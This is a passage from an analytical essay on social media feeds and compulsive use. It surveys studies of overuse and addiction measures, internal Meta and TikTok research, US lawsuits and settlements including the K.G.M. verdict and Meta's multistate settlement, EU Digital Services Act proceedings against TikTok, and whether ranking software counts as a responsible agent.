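| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when the researchers also ask the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Given a straight choice with no money involved, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users chose for everyone to leave.

A person can hold all of these views consistently. Suppose a student values a university without Instagram at $0. If everyone else is on it, using Instagram is worth −$10 to her, because she compares herself with other people and sleeps badly. Staying off it is worth −$60, because she misses invitations and doesn't understand the jokes. She would want $50 to leave by herself, the difference between the two, but she would pay $10 for everyone to leave. An economist who measured only the $50 would wrongly conclude that Instagram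 made her better off.

Using Instagram is the student's best choice as long as her classmates use it, even if she has no self-control problem, and the same is true of each of them. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In their study, users who would prefer a world without the platform most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for still using it.

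The amounts may be inaccurate for several reasons. The researchers said they would carry out the large-scale deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. They acknowledge that the wording of their instructions came close to deception. Students who answered a question about the chance of the deactivation happening put it at about 45%. Only about half of the users who started the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. But 39% of the people who refused to take part in the Instagram study still said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

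The answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, although 60% had chosen to have everyone at their university leave it for four weeks. A month's break with one's classmates is a much smaller step than abolishing TikTok. Some students may also have chosen the break out of generosity, because the researchers promised to pay the other students whatever each of them required. But generosity can't be the whole explanation, because other students faced the same choices about map apps and on average wanted a substantial payment before everyone gave those up.

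This only partly supports the sceptics. The students act for good reasons, as sceptics say users do, but their willingness to use a platform doesn't show that its existence benefits them. The pressure to stay comes more from other users than from the ranking system. A company can still add to that pressure, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make life worse for non-users.

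### A model of an impulsive and a reflective self

The nurse's problem is different because she acts against her own plan. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a platform could cause this problem even if the company wanted only to please her. They compare the company to a host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

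In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and knows when she has seen enough. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide. An item the reflective self wants is worth v to her, later items are worth nothing, and every item takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth W. On average:

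items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula comes from the items she wants, and the second from those she watches after she has had enough. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she wants five items on average, and each one leaves her better off by 1. The table uses these values to show what happens if the platform makes its content harder to stop watching without making it better.

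| p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the reflective self stops opening the app. A company that measured only time spent would see that number rise steadily until the user suddenly left.

Better content can lengthen her visits too. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.875, she watches eight items, as she did when p was 0.75, but her net benefit is 8 instead of 2. A company can't distinguish the two cases by the length of her visits.

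The qualities that make something hard to stop watching can also make it more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. When p goes from 0 to 0.5, she watches six items instead of five and her benefit rises from 5 to 6. At 0.75 she watches eight items and her benefit falls back to 5. More engagement increases her benefit up to a point and then reduces it, so a general rule for or against engaging content would be crude.

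In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants, which is open to question. Someone who plans to read about philosophy and ends up laughing at cat videos may have had a better evening than she planned. They also leave out habit and assume that the reflective self can accurately predict the impulsive self's behaviour, whereas people in the bonus and limit experiment slightly underestimated their own use. They show that overuse isn't evidence of a company's bad intentions, because a company can cause it just by assuming that people want whatever they keep watching, but they don't measure how often actual feeds make people watch too much.

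### What Twitter users said they wanted

One way to test that assumption is to ask people about the posts a feed has chosen for them, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers mixed these with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, then asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

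The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. People did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. These results suggest that engagement can rise without the feed getting better at choosing the political posts people say they want.

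Readers of the algorithm's tweets reported feeling happier, but also more angry, sad and anxious, so it doesn't follow that the algorithm made people miserable. Milli and colleagues had predicted that these tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because a company that tests for repeat visits has reason to put people in a good mood. The finding about preferences applies to political tweets, which are only part of what people read.

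The researchers also used the answers to build a third timeline from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A feed that followed people's stated wishes could therefore serve each of them better while exposing them less to other views. Stated wishes can also mislead, since a person may tell a researcher that she dislikes gossip because the answer sounds respectable.

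### Counting people who are addicted

None of this shows how many people have a serious problem. Researchers often estimate the number with questionnaires based on six signs of addiction listed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation with an activity, needing more of it over time, using it to change one's mood, relapse, withdrawal and conflict with the rest of one's life. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a widely used version, the Bergen scale. It has one question for each sign, answered from 1 to 5, and a total of 24 or more counts as addictive behaviour. Researchers adapted the scale from Facebook to Instagram by replacing the platform's name.

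Critics object that such scales can classify ordinary enthusiasm as a disorder. Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2021) parodied them with the *Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*, which reworded items from scales for problematic social media use to ask about spending time with friends. By the usual methods, 69% of their 807 participants were addicted to their friends. The parody shows that a high score is weak evidence of a problem with social media, though some people may still have one.

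Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the questions asked and the threshold used. In the bonus and limit experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of more severe addiction. The most common sign was checking one's phone immediately after waking, which over 70% often or always did, though many people use their phone as an alarm clock.

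Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, compared how addicted Instagram users thought they were with the symptoms they had. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk. Anderson and Wood think that frequent use is usually habit, and that news reports have taught people to call it addiction. They also found that the label can do harm. According to Nature Asia (2025), people who thought of their use as an addiction blamed both themselves and the platform more for it, and Anderson and Wood recommend that journalists and policymakers use the word more selectively.

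The gap between 18% and 2% is good evidence that many people misuse the clinical word "addiction", but it is less relevant to whether they use Instagram against their own judgement. A woman who loses an hour a night that she wanted for sleep may have few symptoms of addiction and still be right to think something is wrong. Most of the overuse that Allcott and colleagues measured could come from people like her.

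### What Meta and TikTok measured

In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed 20,000 users and matched their answers to records of their activity on the site. The researchers counted use as problematic if a person had trouble controlling it and also blamed it for serious problems with sleep, work or relationships. By this definition, at most 3.1% of American users had problematic use. These people rated Facebook as more valuable to them than other users did.

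A higher figure comes from the internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. Wells, Seetharaman and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Is Facebook Bad for You?* that, in company surveys, about one in eight users described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The newspaper applied that share to Facebook's users worldwide to reach its headline figure of 360 million people. Facebook replied that problematic use is not the same as addiction. The two estimates can both be right, because a survey that counts any effect on a person's life will include many more people than one that requires serious problems and a loss of control.

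When Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, it accidentally made the company's documents public by failing to black out parts of its complaint properly. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) described these passages for NPR in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege*. According to the complaint, TikTok had found that a person forms a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers added that videos can be as short as eight seconds, and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes.

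The 260-video figure comes from TikTok, but the 35 minutes and the word "addicted" come from the lawyers. Watching 260 videos takes about 35 minutes only if each lasts eight seconds (260 × 8 = 2,080 seconds). A company's threshold for habit may also mean only that people who pass it usually come back, as readers of a good newspaper would.

Other passages in the complaint are stronger evidence. In its own research, TikTok associated compulsive use with anxiety and with losses of memory and empathy, and said that it interfered with sleep, work and school. This correlation doesn't show that TikTok caused these problems, but the research does show that the company considered compulsive use real. TikTok also tested a tool that prompted teenagers to limit their time, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The limits in the American phone experiment reduced adults' use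 by 22 minutes a day, but those limits closed the app, and the researchers helped people set them. TikTok said that the complaint quoted misleading passages and took old documents out of context. Outsiders can't fully judge that reply, because they have seen only what the state's lawyers chose to quote.

### Ranking, autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications

People who blame "the algorithm" for compulsive use often mean the whole app, including autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll. These features are separate from ranking, and a company could keep any of them and drop the rest. The bonus and limit experiment measured overuse of entire apps, so its 31% figure can't be divided between ranking and the other features.

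Fairly good evidence shows that ranking alone increases the time people spend on a platform. In both the 2020 election study and the experiment on X, people with ranked feeds used the platform more, although people with chronological feeds could scroll just as far. But neither experiment shows that people regretted the extra time. Milli and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because their participants judged tweets one by one in a survey, where the app's design could not affect their answers.

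Facebook found in its year-long test that notifications can work against a company's interests as well as a user's. In a small experiment on Netflix, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 users turn off autoplay. Those users watched less each day and in shorter sessions, partly because they paused for longer between episodes. The size of the effect may be different for streams of short videos, because watching them differs from watching a series.

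Facebook's 2019 study gives some reason to think that ranking isn't the only cause of problematic use. People with problematic use spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed than other users, and a larger share looking at people's profiles. They also sent more messages and were more likely to respond to notifications. Problematic use of Facebook at that time seems to have had a lot to do with other people. Ranking may matter more on TikTok, where strangers' videos fill most of the feed.

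The features may also strengthen each other's effects. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on a chronological feed without autoplay. Adding ranking raises this to 80, adding autoplay raises it to 70, and adding both raises it to 110. Ranking then adds 20 minutes without autoplay and 40 with it, so its effect depends on whether the app has autoplay. Kleinberg and colleagues expect this kind of interaction, because autoplay does more harm when the next item is hard to stop watching but people don't value it much.

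A company would have to test combinations of features and measure more than time to find out which ones make people act against their own judgement. Allcott and colleagues (2026) suggest distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether people would choose them in advance. A researcher could randomly assign people different combinations of ranking and autoplay for a month, then let everyone choose their settings for the following month, starting the next day. If people who had watched more with autoplay chose to keep it, the extra time was probably worth it to them. If they turned it off, or paid for a limit, the company would have gained time they did not want to give.

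## Who is answerable for what a platform does

When a feed harms someone, a court may have to decide who must answer for it, even if philosophers disagree about what an agent is. The court could blame the people who wrote the posts, the user who kept watching, or the company. It could also decide that nobody is to blame, because software selected the posts and no one could have foreseen the harm.

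### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms that nobody is to blame for. We normally blame a person for what a machine does only if she could have known how it would behave and had control over it. The maker of a saw with a loose blade meets both conditions. But a learning system keeps changing in response to what it encounters, so neither its programmer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

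Feeds seem to fit his description. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, nobody told the program to polarise its users. The engineer in Pepp and colleagues' example did not know that his software would learn to show calls for insurrection next to gun advertisements.

One reply is that people are responsible for what a program does if they chose its objective, such as getting clicks, and kept it. They can expect a capable system told to raise a single number to find ways of doing so that they would not have approved, even if they can't predict which. Likewise, a man who lets a fierce dog roam near a school is to blame if it bites a child, even though he could not have known which child it would bite.

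A platform's managers are often easier to blame for keeping an objective than for choosing it, because they can more plausibly claim ignorance at launch than a year later. Facebook's managers may not have been able to foresee the effects of changing the feed in early 2018, but by the end of that year their own researchers had given them evidence of what the new formula rewarded.

This reply works only for harms that somebody measures. If a feed slowly changed people's tastes and every A/B test was too short to detect it, the company could keep the same objective for years without knowing about the effect. Defenders of the reply therefore need to add that companies have a duty to look for such effects. Knowledge may also be spread among employees, so that the researcher who sees the problem can't change the formula, and the manager who could change it hasn't read the report. That is a reason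 to hold the company answerable as a group agent, as well as the individuals in it.

### Whose speech a recommendation is

American law gives companies two reasons to care whose choice a recommendation is. The First Amendment protects a publisher's editorial choices from the government. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post. A company benefits most if a court treats its feed as the company's own expression under the First Amendment and as other people's content under Section 230.

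*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for fuller analysis. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

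Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but suggested in a concurrence that the constitutional position might be different if an algorithm simply showed each user whatever it predicted she would like. Barrett also imagined platform owners who ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to decide which posts those are. She left open whether a human being with free-speech rights would then have made an expressive choice.

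Her question is awkward for companies because the more independent the software is, the weaker a company's claim that the feed is its own speech. A manager who demotes false claims of voter fraud is expressing a view about those claims. An employee who decides that a comment counts as much as 15 likes has also made a choice, but it is harder to say what idea it expresses. At Kuaishou, software sets the weights, so employees only partly make even that choice.

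In *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided two months after *Moody*, a federal appeals court revived part of a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. She died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on Nylah's "For You" page. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, then TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's speech.

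The judges attributed the recommendation to the company even though no employee had picked the video. Their use of *Moody* is questionable, because the Supreme Court had not ruled on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. They answered that TikTok's algorithm, as the lawsuit described it, also used details such as a user's age. But using a viewer's age doesn't make a program more like an editor. Other courts have disagreed with the result. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered Facebook's algorithm in a lawsuit that blamed it for radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

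### The K.G.M. trial

Lawyers for young users argued that the app was a product with a dangerous design, like a ladder with weak rungs. This argument does not depend on whose speech a feed is. The judge in Los Angeles accepted that claims about "product design and other non-speech issues" fell outside Section 230, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026).

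The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old Californian identified in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long", and that it had addicted her and made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants. WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) adds recommendation algorithms to the list. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

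Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. According to YouTube's data, she had watched Shorts, its endless stream of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since Shorts began. The companies also questioned whether social media addiction was scientifically valid, as FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* reports.

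The plaintiff's lawyers had to show only that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the apps were the only or main cause. This made the defence's task hard, because a badly designed app can be a substantial factor even if a troubled childhood is one too.

On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that they knew or should have known of the danger to minors and had failed to warn about it adequately. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation. After finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, it added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta had to pay 70% of each sum, or $4.2 million in total, and YouTube 30%, or $1.8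 million.

KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first time a jury found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. The jurors found negligence and a failure to warn, which are failings of the companies that made and ran the apps, not defects in the software. They therefore blamed the companies' conduct rather than treating the software as though it had acted alone.

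The verdict is much weaker evidence about feeds in general. The jurors considered one woman's life and a whole set of features, so nobody can tell from their answers whether they would have blamed ranking without autoplay and notifications. Meta and Google said they would appeal. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, but an appeals court could still reject the legal theory behind it.

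No second jury in Los Angeles has tested that theory. The next two young people whose cases were chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. A trial of claims by two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., then reached jury selection in late October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. two days after jury selection began, which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled with both teenagers on 2 November, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Companies may settle because they expect to lose or because a trial would cost more, so these deals don't show who was right.

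### Meta's settlement with the states

A larger case began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried it on behalf of 29 states. The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, hiding the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm, according to Fortune (2026).

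Meta settled in the second week, without admitting wrongdoing. Other states joined the agreement, and the judge entered it as a binding judgment on the same day, 26 August, as ComplexDiscovery reports. News reports gave different totals because they counted different things:

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $11.66 billion | Guaranteed payments to the states |
| $16.68 billion | Guaranteed payments plus $5.02 billion that depends on what Meta's rivals do |
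| About $16.8 billion | The same, plus $75 million for the states' legal costs |
| $17.1 billion | Another count of the same agreement, with a larger guaranteed part |
| About $18 billion | The $17.1 billion plus a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion |

The figures in Clyde & Co's *Meta's Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement* (2026) come from the consent judgment and total about $16.8 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains the addition of Texas. The gap between $16.8 billion and $17.1 billion is harder to trace but comes at least partly from the guaranteed payments, which Expert Institute puts at $12.19 billion.

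Meta will pay over ten years. Even the full $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives for 2025. Changes to the apps could therefore matter more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18:

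- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10pm to 7am or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes or reactions
- no image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed without personalised ranking

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, and the company must not make misleading statements about its safety features. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties, the daily limit falls to one hour, the night block runs from 10pm to 7am, and Meta owes the states the conditional payments. This arrangement reduces the risk that teenagers move to another app, in which case Meta would lose users and no one would be protected.

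The time limits take effect even if a teenager does nothing, and the evidence favours that approach. Jurors in Oakland saw an internal document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's optional "Take a Break" feature, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. That figure is also a reason to doubt that offering a non-personalised feed will have much effect. People with chronological feeds spent less time on Meta's apps in the 2020 election study, but the researchers had assigned them those feeds. If few teenagers choose to switch, most will still see ranked feeds.

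The agreement also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, complains in the same article that the agreement relies too much on parents when the company should make the product safe. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) suggests that Meta's core recommendation business survives largely intact. The states made Meta answerable for how long teenagers use its apps and how openly it describes the risks, but they let the company decide what its ranking system optimizes for.

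Some legal claims can be decided without asking whether an algorithm acted, because they concern what a company told the public, which people at the company decide. A jury in New Mexico found that Meta had deceived Facebook users about how private their data was and how the company dealt with hate speech. In October 2026 the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, which Meta plans to challenge, according to The Korea Times.

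### The European Commission and TikTok

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, before anyone sues. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks. A regulator can find a breach without proving that a platform made any particular person ill. The duty to assess risks also partly addresses Matthias's problem, because a company that never checks for an effect can no longer use its ignorance as an excuse.

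The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it reached the preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could put people into "autopilot mode" and lead to compulsive use. It also found that people could too easily dismiss TikTok's tools for limiting screen time. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to change its basic design, for example by gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

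In July the Commission issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors, and on 6 November it issued preliminary findings on "rabbit holes". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it.

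None of these findings is final. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026). The Commission could then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If turnover reached the $186 billion that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

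In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026), Isola argues that addictive design is best understood as a configuration of the whole service, in which interface features, users' data and algorithms together keep people engaged. This account of the cause resembles the whole-network view, but the legal duty falls on the provider alone because only the provider can change the configuration. A court can therefore accept that a harm arose from everyone's interaction and still hold one party answerable for it.

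### Whether design can be separated from speech

Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, thinks the American verdicts threaten every website that carries other people's posts. He asks readers to imagine a version of Instagram in which every video shows paint drying. The app would still have infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but nobody would become addicted or sue. He concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so liability for design is really liability for speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Techdirt quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and the way it arranges them.

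The paint example shows that the harm requires content, but design may still contribute to it. Similarly, nobody drowns in an empty swimming pool, but an owner who fills a pool without fencing it may be negligent. A fairer test would keep the videos the same and change the design. When researchers had Netflix viewers turn off autoplay, they watched less each day even though the same programmes were available.

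Masnick's objection is stronger against rules on ranking than against rules on autoplay. A company can turn off autoplay without considering what the videos are about, but it can stop recommending long runs of videos about sadness only if a person or program decides which videos those are. The Commission's November finding therefore comes closer to regulating speech than its February one, and an American court would probably treat a similar order with more suspicion. Regulators could partly avoid this problem by requiring feeds to offer variety on every subject or to rely less on watch time, but such rules would still change which posts people see.

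He is also right to worry about small websites. Even a hobby forum that lists posts newest first has chosen a design. A plaintiff would have trouble proving that its owner knew of a danger and negligently ignored it, but the owner might have to pay lawyers for years to win. Section 230 helps small sites partly because it can end a lawsuit early. A rule limited to very large platforms, like the European one, protects small sites better than a general theory of defective design.

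### What calling a platform an agent would change

Under ordinary law, a company is unlikely to escape responsibility for its ranking system just because the system is an agent. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even though employees are agents in the fullest sense. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a grieving customer after its website's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission.

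To shield the company, the law would have to go further and make the software itself liable. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. Many experts objected that this would let manufacturers escape their responsibilities. The objection is stronger for a feed, because a ranking system owns nothing with which to compensate K.G.M., and a fine would not deter it. The only way to penalise it is to change its objective or its training, and the company decides both.

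The label could still help a company in a narrower way. Negligence depends on what people could reasonably foresee, so a company might tell a jury that its software had found a harmful strategy by itself. This would not have helped Meta or YouTube in the K.G.M. case, because the jurors found that both knew or should have known of the danger. It might help an employer whose engineer took reasonable care and was surprised, as in the Instagram example. But a company that calls its software an agent admits to releasing something that pursues a goal by means the company cannot predict. Juries may reasonably expect more care from such a company, and it could also lose some free-speech protection if Barrett's doubts prevailed.

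The maker of a mere tool usually has to warn users about dangers it already knows, such as a sharp blade. A feed that learns may behave differently next month and from one user to the next, so one initial warning is not enough. Its owner has reason to test it before release, keep checking its effects, record what the feed learned from, and be able to withdraw it. Similarly, the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to repeat their risk assessments at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

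These duties apply whether or not a platform counts as an agent. Drug companies also have to watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale, although medicines have no goals. Unlike a medicine, a retrained feed changes in response to how people react to it. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* can identify this difference, so it could help regulators decide which systems need the closest supervision. Reddit's old "hot" formula would need little supervision compared with a program like Kuaishou's, for which regulators would want to know how far ahead it looks and what it learns to do to its users.

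Whether a platform is an agent might also affect what a warning should contain. The jury in Los Angeles found that the companies had failed to warn of a danger to minors. They could have given that warning without describing the feed as an agent. Crook also wants people to recognise that the feed is pursuing a goal, but a court has little reason to require a warning about this without evidence that it works better than a plain one.

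If users were parts of the agent, a company might argue that users share the blame. People who post threats or lies are already answerable for what they post, and the design cases do not change that. Watching does not make a user answerable in the same way. K.G.M. supplied data to YouTube from the age of six, but she did not choose its objective and could not have known what the software learned from her viewing about keeping other children on the app.
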